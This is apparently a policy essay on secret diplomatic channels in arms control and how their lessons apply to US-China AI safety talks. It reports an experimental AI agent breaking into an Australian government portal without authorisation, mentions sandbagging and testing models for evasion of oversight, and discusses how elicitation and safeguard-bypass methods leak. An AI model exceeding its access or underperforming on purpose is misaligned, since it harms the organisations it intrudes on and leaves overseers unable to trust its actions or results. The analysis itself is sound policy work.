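*Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret tapes to reconstruct what followed. Nixon hid the channel from Secretary of State William Rogers, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. For four months Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, knew more about the American position than the American negotiators did. Kissinger told Dobrynin that Soviet diplomats mustn't mention the two men's conversations to other Americans, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that winter. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he also briefed Dobrynin on what to keep from Rogers.

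The channel wasn't especially fast. Dobrynin reported agreement in principle by early February, but Kissinger waited until late April for Moscow to accept the basic terms, partly because Soviet leaders were busy with a party congress. Nixon and Kissinger also spent a lot of time on a cover story because they feared Rogers or Smith might resign. In February Nixon arranged a meeting with Rogers for the record and made a vague remark about "writing a letter or something". He later cited this as proof that he had consulted Rogers.

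In May the two sets of negotiations came into conflict when Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, suggested to him that the two governments combine a treaty on defences with a freeze on offensive missiles. Semenov went into detail during a five-hour conversation on a boat. Smith took this for a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it, unaware that Kissinger had already offered Dobrynin much the same thing.

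Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints the transcript, in which Kissinger says he can't correct Smith because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer, and kept asking whether Semenov had made a formal proposal or only hinted at one. Wiesner and Fedorov had caused similar confusion in 1962, but they had been speaking informally. This time Kissinger and Smith both represented their government, and Smith didn't know that Kissinger was talking to Dobrynin.

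### The wording of the May announcement

On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on a treaty limiting missile defences and that, "together with concluding" it, they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Kissinger had tried to add the word "simultaneously" to the private letter from the Soviet premier. Dobrynin said the meaning was already clear and that going back to Moscow would cause a delay. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in his own memoranda.

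Within days the Soviet delegation said it would turn to the offensive freeze only after the two sides had fully negotiated the treaty on defences. Kissinger saw this as a trick to separate the two subjects. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he later quoted Dobrynin's claim that "no problems arose" over what the two men had said to each other during the talks. They may have remembered their conversations the same way, but Kissinger's memoranda recorded only the American interpretation, and the Soviet delegation didn't follow it.

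The Soviet government had apparently examined the text more carefully. Dobrynin told Kissinger that, for the first time in his nine years in the job, "the whole govt." had worked on each sentence. He may have been flattering Kissinger or excusing the delay, but no American department had the chance to do the same.

Smith saw the announcement over breakfast on 19 May, the day before its release. His *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the Office of the Historian, records that he told Kissinger the drafting was imprecise and weakened the American bargaining position, because it assumed that the two sides would reach a treaty on defences. Kissinger promised to try to make one correction but said he could not make any others. Smith liked the result but refused to take responsibility for the drafting. He also expected NATO to resent the procedure and urged Rogers to warn the British and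 Japanese governments.

Rogers was more upset. "Why didn't you tell me that you were doing this?" he asked, according to the diary of Nixon's chief of staff. Nixon badly wanted the credit, but he and Rogers had to keep up the pretence in public. When a CBS reporter said that Smith and Semenov had struck the deal, Kissinger couldn't correct him without revealing the channel.

### Submarine missiles

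The January offer had left submarine missiles for a later American proposal, and "certain measures" could be read as including or excluding them. The analyst Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that these missiles were still the last big unresolved issue in the spring of 1972.

He quotes a tape from 31 March. Rogers had told Dobrynin that the United States wanted to include submarine missiles, then had to admit that he didn't know any details. Dobrynin knew them because Kissinger had told him. Nixon was inclined to leave the missiles out. Kissinger said he didn't really want to include them either, but couldn't see how to go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

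By late May the negotiators were discussing a Soviet ceiling of 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The Soviet Union would have to retire older weapons for each modern submarine above a starting number. To reach the ceiling, it would have to retire weapons for 14 submarines if the starting number was 48, or for 20 if it was 42.

On 21 May, five days before the signing, Kissinger (1972) told Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that 48 submarines was unacceptable and that the real figure was about 41 to 43. *Memorandum of Conversations*, from the Office of the Historian, then shows him offering to accept 48 if it included every Soviet nuclear-powered submarine with missiles. Smith was in Helsinki with the delegation, trying to turn changing instructions into a text. In one reply, he warned that stating the conditions was easier than writing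 a formula "that could be explained logically", and that this was the best he could do in the time available.

The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. Senator Henry Jackson attacked the unequal numbers, and Congress asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Krepon argues that the secrecy produced no better outcome and contributed to the backlash against SALT. But the numbers were unequal mainly because the Soviet Union was building submarines and the United States wasn't at the time. Negotiating openly would not have removed that imbalance, though it would have given Smith's team more than a few days to work out how to count the submarines and explain the result.

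### Was the secrecy necessary?

Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told the National Security Archive that he didn't doubt the delegations could have reached a similar outcome if they had been free to explore the same ideas. Semenov's conversations with Smith partly support this, since they covered many of the same ideas. But by then Moscow had been considering Kissinger's offer for four months, so the conversations don't show that Semenov would have been equally flexible in January.

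Kissinger replies that officials and delegations handled at least 90% of the SALT negotiations through the regular system. He says the channel was there to break deadlocks, using options that the departments had already studied. He thus answers the charge that he negotiated without expert support, but not Smith's complaint, because someone who has studied the options still can't correct the wording of an announcement he hasn't seen.

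Nixon could have had Smith make the same offer. That would have risked a leak or a fight among the departments, but the tapes also show that Nixon was determined to get personal credit before the 1972 election, so at least some of the secrecy served his campaign.

Kissinger also noticed that the method stopped working well once people knew about it. Officials who expected him to break every deadlock took the most extreme position their department could defend and left him to make the concessions. He still thought the channel had achieved a great deal. Later administrations observed the limits on offensive weapons even after they formally lapsed. But he said the channel had done considerable harm to people and procedures, and was "not a precedent for the future".

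### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze, who had argued against postponing the hydrogen bomb test in 1952, served on the SALT delegation that Kissinger bypassed. In 1982 he tried a private approach of his own while leading American negotiations with the Soviet Union over medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. NATO planned to deploy new American missiles there from late 1983 unless the talks succeeded.

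On 16 July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 ballistic missile with three warheads, for a total of 225 warheads. Each American launcher would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles, for a total of 300. In return for having more warheads, the United States would give up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach its targets in minutes, whereas cruise missiles took hours.

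Neither man had authority to agree to this, so they took it home as an idea to explore. The Defense Department objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept its fast missiles, and Reagan agreed. The Soviet government rejected the package too. West Germany was due to host the Pershing IIs, but its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had no chance to comment before the two governments decided. He later said he would have supported the package.

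If Schmidt had spoken up earlier, he might have strengthened Nitze's case in Washington, but he wouldn't have removed the Soviet objection. The failure did little damage, because neither leader had promised anything and both could go back to their public positions. The talks broke down when the American missiles arrived in November 1983. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate this whole class of missiles, going much further than the walk in the woods proposal.

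### The Oman channel

Iran was enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had been negotiating with Iran for years, with little success. In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, secretly met Iranian officials in Oman, whose ruler had offered to help. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013. The meetings became more productive after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election that June.

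Because the talks were secret, the Americans could explore whether to accept some enrichment in Iran under strict limits. Obama would have found this hard to suggest in public while Congress and Israel were demanding that Iran stop enrichment altogether. Iranian officials also had opponents at home who objected to any direct talks with Washington.

Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel at the end of September 2013, and the other negotiating governments learned of it that autumn. In early November the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to a draft that Americans and Iranians had largely prepared. He wanted firmer limits on a reactor that could produce plutonium. The six powers tightened the text and signed an interim deal with Iran on 24 November, the day news organisations revealed the Oman meetings. Netanyahu called the deal a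 "historic mistake", and Saudi officials complained that Washington had not kept them informed.

France learned of the channel late but still had time to change the text, whereas Smith had only one day's notice in 1971. France's objection delayed the deal by only about two weeks.

### Moniz and Salehi

By early 2015 the diplomats needed help with the technical terms of a final agreement. Ernest Moniz, a physicist and the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, joined the talks in February. Reporters knew they were meeting, but most of the calculations stayed private.

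The American side judged proposals by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. Breakout time gets shorter if Iran has more centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), better ones, or a larger stock of partly enriched uranium. The negotiators could therefore trade one limit against another, for example by allowing a few hundred extra centrifuges in return for a smaller stock.

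American leaders had decided that Iran should need at least a year to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, up from the two or three months they thought it would have needed in 2013. Scientists at American national laboratories could then test each proposal against that figure. The American experts at Geneva in 1958 had no such target. The July 2015 agreement limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

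### Congress and the American exit

Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. The act gave Congress time to examine the agreement before Obama could lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. To block the deal, both chambers had to pass a resolution of disapproval and, if Obama vetoed it, override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September, opponents won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to end debate, so the resolution never reached Obama.

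The agreement therefore went into effect even though most senators opposed it. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Obama instead made a political commitment, which a later president could drop without asking Congress. Trump dropped it in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

Secrecy probably explains only a small part of this weakness. The Oman channel had been public for almost two years when the Senate voted, and senators had the text of the agreement. Opponents complained mainly that some limits would expire, that Iran could keep enriching uranium, and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Trump gave similar reasons for leaving. Britain, France and Germany had more reason than most senators to resent the secret talks, but they tried to save the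 agreement in 2018.

The best argument against the secrecy is that it postponed the dispute with Congress. If Obama had consulted a few senior senators in 2012, he might have learned earlier that he couldn't get a treaty, or which extra limits might have won some votes. But a leak could have ended the talks, and by 2015 Republican opposition was so broad that changes to the text might have made little difference.

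### The 2014 climate announcement

The United States and China used a similar method with less trouble in 2014. During a visit to Beijing in February, Secretary of State John Kerry suggested a joint climate announcement, and Obama followed up with a letter to Xi. Small teams negotiated privately for months. On 12 November the two presidents announced their targets together in Beijing, which surprised most other governments. Obama said the United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

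Each president announced a goal for his own country, which he planned to pursue mainly through powers he already had. Neither needed to admit inspectors or give up a weapon. Other countries lost nothing by learning late, since they could still set their own targets, and the announcement helped lead to the Paris climate agreement a year later. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a bilateral success, but it also involved the easiest problem to handle in secret.

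Private negotiation produced a joint announcement, but the American commitment still depended on who was president. Republican leaders in Congress attacked the American target, and Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris agreement. Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again.

| Case | Who was left out | When they learned | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stassen's memorandum, 1957 | British and West German leaders | Within days of the Soviet delegation | The allies protested, then joined in revised proposals, and the talks failed. |
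| SALT, 1971 | Rogers, Laird, Smith's delegation and NATO allies | The day before the announcement or when it came out | The two sides disputed the wording, but signed two agreements in 1972. |
| Walk in the woods, 1982 | NATO allies, including West Germany | After the package had failed | Both capitals kept their earlier positions. |
| Oman, 2012–13 | Israel, Gulf states, most of Congress and the other negotiating powers | In autumn 2013 | Iran and the six powers reached a deal in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018. |
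| Climate, 2014 | Most other governments and Congress | When the presidents announced it | The announcement helped prepare the Paris agreement, which the United States later left twice. |

Leaving people out caused the most trouble when the leaders still needed their cooperation. Stassen's inspection zones required the consent of European governments, and Kissinger needed Smith's delegation to turn a loose announcement into exact limits. Obama could offer Iran relief from sanctions without winning a majority in Congress, but he couldn't make it last beyond his presidency.

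## What AI experts can show a rival without giving too much away

When Moniz and Salehi negotiated over centrifuges in 2015, each could check the other's calculations because the physics of uranium is the same in the United States and Iran. American and Chinese AI experts have no such shared calculation. To convince each other that a model is or isn't dangerous, they have to show test results, some of which are secret.

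### How secrets get out

Proliferation is one of the two leaks described in the IAPS brief, and safety experts can cause it by sharing safety methods that also improve a model. For example, many developers have people rate a model's answers and then train it on the ratings. This makes the model less likely to do harm, but it also makes the model easier to direct, which is useful for both military and civilian purposes.

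The other leak, unintended capabilities disclosure, usually happens by implication. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing whether its models can help with making biological weapons, her listeners may conclude that the models have become good enough to be worth testing. They may draw a similar conclusion if a company suddenly tightens its precautions. If they guess wrong, they will worry about an ability that doesn't exist.

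IAPS gives several reasons for a government to care about what its experts reveal. A rival that learns it is behind in cyber defence may invest more in attack. It may also learn that the AI systems running a power grid are fragile, or act more boldly once it knows what it faces. The effect on the race to build better AI is less clear. IAPS cites one mathematical model in which disclosure makes the race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments sometimes reveal a capability on purpose to calm a rival, and IAPS doesn't count that as a leak.

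### What each part of a test reveals

An evaluation has four parts that experts could share separately. Take a test of whether a model can break into computer networks.

The task set is the collection of practice networks the model has to attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a numerical test can guide someone trying to build a dangerous model. Developers may also train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and get scores that are too high. If the practice networks imitate a real power grid, they may show an attacker where the real one is weak.

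Testers use elicitation methods, such as special prompts, extra training, software tools and repeated attempts, to draw out everything the model can do. These methods are the most sensitive part of the test because they can improve a model as well as measure it. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their models.

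The score passes on hardly any know-how, but it discloses the capability directly.

Testers also try to get past the model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with an attack. A company that describes which tricks worked gives a rival a way to misuse the product and may also reveal something about the model's design or training data.

A low score means little unless the listener knows how hard the testers tried to get a higher one. The Chinese would therefore most need to see the elicitation methods, which the Americans would most want to hide. In Singapore, a Chinese expert requested access to the model itself. That would have removed the doubt, but only by showing Beijing exactly what the model could do.

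### Safe, contested and unsafe topics

Most of the topics IAPS considers low-risk are about rules. Using only published material, experts can discuss how much access an auditor needs, which red lines developers should respect, and what each country has learned from regulating AI. IAPS also includes a few technical subjects that are unlikely to make a model more useful, such as detecting unusual behaviour.

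In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the governments to start with testing for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. But he says they shouldn't explain the prompts they use to get sensitive data out of models, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical cooperation and think rivals can more easily work together on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Singer's priorities conflict with this view less than they seem to. Much of the risk Bucknall and colleagues see in evaluations comes from sharing elicitation methods and from joint tests, in which each side might get privileged access to the other's models. Singer mainly wants the two sides to discuss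 how to run tests, which is closer to writing a protocol.

They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without describing the bomb. AI experts will often find it harder to explain a safety method without describing the model it works on.

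| Topic | Risk of a leak | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' access, red lines, lessons from regulation | Low | Experts can rely on published material. |
| Protection of model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned | Low for general standards, high for details | A thief could use a description of a company's defences. |
| Tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Contested | A rival has little use for such a model, but the methods may help it build better agents. |
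| Training on human ratings | Contested | It makes a model both safer and more useful. |
| Dangerous behaviour in unreleased models | Contested | It would make talks more productive, but it discloses capabilities. |
| Prompts and extra training that bring out hacking or weapons skills | High | A rival could apply them to its own models. |
| Specialist biological knowledge for models | High | It could help someone make a weapon. |

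A topic also has to interest both sides. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. They found strong agreement on reliability and on telling users how a system works, moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, and weak agreement on privacy. They recommend that officials discuss how to test for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies could handle ordinary product safety, and Track II groups could explore newer ideas such as registering powerful models.

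The results show where the two countries' documents agree, but not what is safe to share. For example, both countries want to stop thieves from stealing model weights, but neither should describe its security measures. Moderate agreement can also hide a large difference. A state-linked Chinese institute's tests covered hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas American policy focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The American documents also relied heavily on a 2023 Biden executive order that the government has since withdrawn.

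These lists are less independent than they look. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both academic papers, an IAPS researcher contributed to one of them, and no contributor to any of the four works listed a Chinese institution as an employer. The lists mostly show what Western researchers think is safe. Chinese officials reportedly worried that travelling researchers would reveal China's progress, and they might disagree about what is safe.

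### A test with a sealed result

Suppose the two governments want to know whether either has a model that can attack industrial networks without human help. They agree on 200 practice tasks and a danger threshold of 40 completed tasks, and each tests its own model at home. The American model completes 58 tasks and the Chinese model 31. (The numbers are invented.) Each government announces only whether its model crossed the threshold.

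These announcements reveal much less than the scores would. Of the 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, "crossed" is consistent with 161 and "not crossed" with 40. But a rival who hears the answer for every new model will learn roughly when the other side reached the threshold.

Each government also publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the full result without revealing it. The testers write a record, *m*, and choose a long secret random number, *r*. They then publish C = H(r, m), where H is a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from C to the record, or to find a different record that produces the same C. Without the random number, a rival who expected the record to contain only a score could calculate the codes for all 201 possible scores and look for a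 match.

To open the commitment later, Washington hands over *r* and *m*. Chinese experts can then check the record without trusting anyone, by calculating C themselves. If the codes match, the Americans had written this exact record by the day they published their code and haven't changed a character since.

But a match doesn't prove that the record is true or that the test was good. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of completing each task in one attempt. With one attempt at each of the 200 tasks, it will complete about 16, well below the threshold. With ten independent attempts at each, its chance per task rises to 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and it will complete about 113. The protocol therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time. Even then, a team that writes poor prompts will get a reassuringly low score without breaking any rule.

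A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) lists sandbagging among the risks in its framework. A government whose model did this could report a false result in good faith.

The commitment also covers only the model a government chose to test. Beijing could test an old model and never declare a stronger one. Including a code for the model's weights in the record would stop Beijing from swapping models afterwards, but wouldn't show that no other model existed. Bucknall and colleagues discuss ways to check how much computing power a developer has used, which might expose a large undeclared training run. But inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its chips and security systems, the same problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

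If the two countries write the testing software together, either could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

AI models go out of date quickly, so a score that is secret in January may be harmless to reveal by December. Elicitation methods may stay sensitive for longer, so testers should commit to them separately and open only the score at first. The mathematics cannot force a government to open its commitments, though. The scheme would mainly guard against a government that rewrites its results after an accident, and would do little against one that cheated before the test.

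### Why seismologists had it easier

American and Soviet scientists disagreed in 1959 about the size of the Blanca nuclear explosion, but both could study recordings of it. Seismic waves from an underground test cross borders, so each country can measure its rival's explosions with its own instruments. Testing an AI model in Hangzhou, however, produces no signal that instruments in California can detect.

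In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a similar comparison with nuclear inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement can detect harmful behaviour by an AI before it happens. Some researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

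Seismologists also had time, because the rock under Nevada didn't change while they spent the 1960s looking for a better way to identify explosions. Singer notes that AI models change even after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow more than fivefold in the 17 months the Brookings-Tsinghua group took to add ten terms to its glossary.

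Officials also depend on companies, which might play down a danger to release a product. Singer wants officials to use the companies' expertise while remembering their interests. Eisenhower could check the AEC's advice with Killian's scientists, but a government can get a second opinion on an unreleased AI model only if the developer lets somebody else test it.

### Chinese tests of American models

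Experts can avoid some of these problems by testing the other country's released models themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published its first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. It covered seven areas, including hacking, deception and self-replication, and Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. For an update in February 2026, Liu and colleagues selected eight Chinese models and five American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

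American companies can compare these results with their own without either government handing over a secret. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. The remark is general and reported second-hand, and it doesn't show which results matched. Still, Clark was talking about measurements, and people are less likely to agree on those out of politeness than on a statement about red lines.

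American researchers can repeat the tests on Chinese models more easily than Chinese researchers can repeat them on American models. Liu and colleagues describe six of the eight Chinese models as open-source, so an American laboratory can download and test the same files. Four of the five American models are proprietary, so Chinese researchers have to use them through services the companies control, and a company can change the model or cut off access.

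Agreement between two laboratories may also come from shared blind spots. For one set of hacking tests, Liu and colleagues used CyBench, a collection of challenges that other researchers had designed. The models solved the easier challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their mistakes. The team stopped accepting new models on 31 January 2026, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos's success at finding software flaws. Mythos was probably much better than the older models, but a different team might also have got more out of those models. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

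More testers would help. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), many of them at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, have published another set of frontier-risk evaluations in China, *ForesightSafety Bench*. If researchers in Shanghai, Beijing and California got the same result with different methods, officials in either country would find it hard to dismiss as the other side's propaganda. But the researchers could compare results only for publicly available models, and the most dangerous models may never be released.

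### What an incident notice must contain

If a model breaks into a foreign computer, it may leave traces that the victim can examine. These traces are the closest thing in AI to the seismic signal from a nuclear test, but somebody has to look for them.

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent at the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without its full set of safeguards. The company had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model struggled to find the figures, it discovered a way into the portal. OpenAI said it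 had not authorised this and had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

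The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company also used the statement to apologise for the breach and for its response. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI later conceded to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

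A useful notice would first have to reach an official who is expecting it and confirms receipt. It should give the time of the break-in, the flaw the model used, the commands it ran and the files it read or changed, so that the victim can check these details against its logs and fix the flaw. It should also state whether the activity has stopped and which other organisations were affected. OpenAI's review found activity involving four Australian public bodies, though not all of it involved break-ins.

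The sender should also state what it has not yet checked. "No evidence" can mean that investigators searched everything and found nothing, or that they have barely started. Because waiting until the facts are certain would leave the victim exposed, a government could reasonably send an incomplete warning within a day if it promised a correction by a fixed date.

Between rivals, the hardest part would be explaining what the model had been told to do. OpenAI's story about skin medicines is odd enough to be believable, and it was told to an ally, Australia. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, officials in Beijing would probably have suspected an attack by American intelligence, as the Thailand exercise suggests. The company's logs could support its story, but they might also reveal how it trains its models. OpenAI could publish a cryptographic commitment to the logs with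 the first warning and show selected parts later. This would let the Chinese side check that nobody had changed the logs since the warning, but not that the logs were genuine to begin with.

The notice doesn't need to include the model's test scores or training methods. It inevitably reveals that the model can break into a government server, but the victim could learn that from its own records. The case also weakens IAPS's distinction between the ability to attack others and the ability to evade oversight. A model that can get into a server on its own to finish a research task might use the same skill to hide from its developer.

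Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be, and who should receive which information. If officials set the threshold by damage alone, they might leave out the Medicare breach, since OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. A rival government would still want to know if a foreign company's AI agent had run commands on a government server.

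## The official US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for incident notices of this kind, but the public knows about it mainly from one sentence in each government's summary of the September 2026 summit. By then, the two governments had held one unsuccessful meeting on AI, gone more than two years without another, and resumed talks on AI as part of a tariff negotiation.

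### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. Diplomats from the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and agencies with technical knowledge took part in supporting roles. These were the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator.

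Singer writes that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese officials hoped to get American export controls on chips lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch between the delegations that pulled the discussion towards politics and trade, but they say the meeting was about military uses of AI. Since well-informed Americans still disagree about the meeting's purpose, the participants may have disagreed about it too.

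The two governments published separate summaries of the talks and issued no joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both said they wanted to continue, but they planned no joint project.

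Ryan Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a conversation with Edelman for Brookings. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result, and that officials should settle both before they met again.

That would have exposed the disagreement over chips earlier but not resolved it, because the United States was unwilling to ease its controls in return for promises about safety. With more warning, officials might have agreed on a narrower meeting or decided not to hold one. Secrecy had little to do with the failure, since both governments acknowledged the meeting and each published its main complaint.

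### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Six months later, Biden and Xi met at a summit in Lima, and the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The timing is consistent with that claim, but if each government already favoured the restraint, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue, they might have made the statement without the talks.

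The statement was easier to reach than an agreement on the Geneva agenda, because neither country had to give up a weapon, a chip or any information. It also leaves a lot open. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and ranks the possible responses, and a president has eight minutes to choose one, a human still decides, as the statement requires, but he has no time to check the system's output. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and wants detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk. He would also like Britain, France and Russia to join the commitment.

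### An agreement to talk, May 2026

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue and focused on chip controls. The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 renewed interest in talks, and AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May.

On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

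The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. US and Chinese officials could therefore have spent the summer preparing for different meetings, as they had before the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander worried about another mismatch when they heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body.

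Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that Beijing never officially confirmed. They took about 18 weeks to begin. Hass pointed out that the presidents had announced the dialogue knowing they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress by then. The two sides met that deadline with only a few days to spare.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

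Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with the United States, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. On 21 September Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the trade teams had discussed AI. Three days later, according to Global Times, China's commerce ministry mentioned the discussion in one sentence of a statement mostly about tariffs and trade.

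The heads of these delegations were better matched than in Geneva, since each was his president's main trade negotiator. But the public accounts named no AI specialists on either side. China had put diplomats in charge of one round and trade officials in charge of the next, although other agencies normally handle technical negotiations on AI.

The trade consultations gave the dialogue a regular schedule and the attention of both presidents. They also made it vulnerable to the breakdown of a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China broke off military talks in 2022 over Taiwan, and either government could drop the AI talks just as easily over tariffs.

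Trump, meanwhile, was telling the public that he wanted no new controls. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Later that day, Xi stood next to Trump and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

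In New York, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy did not fully match its public position. The two may have been more compatible than they looked, because a president could oppose limits on what companies build and still want to be notified of incidents. But Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that Bessent could offer anything beyond notification.

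### The two governments' texts

The White House released its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government released its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, quotes the passages on AI from both accounts. The passages are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
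| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it. |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

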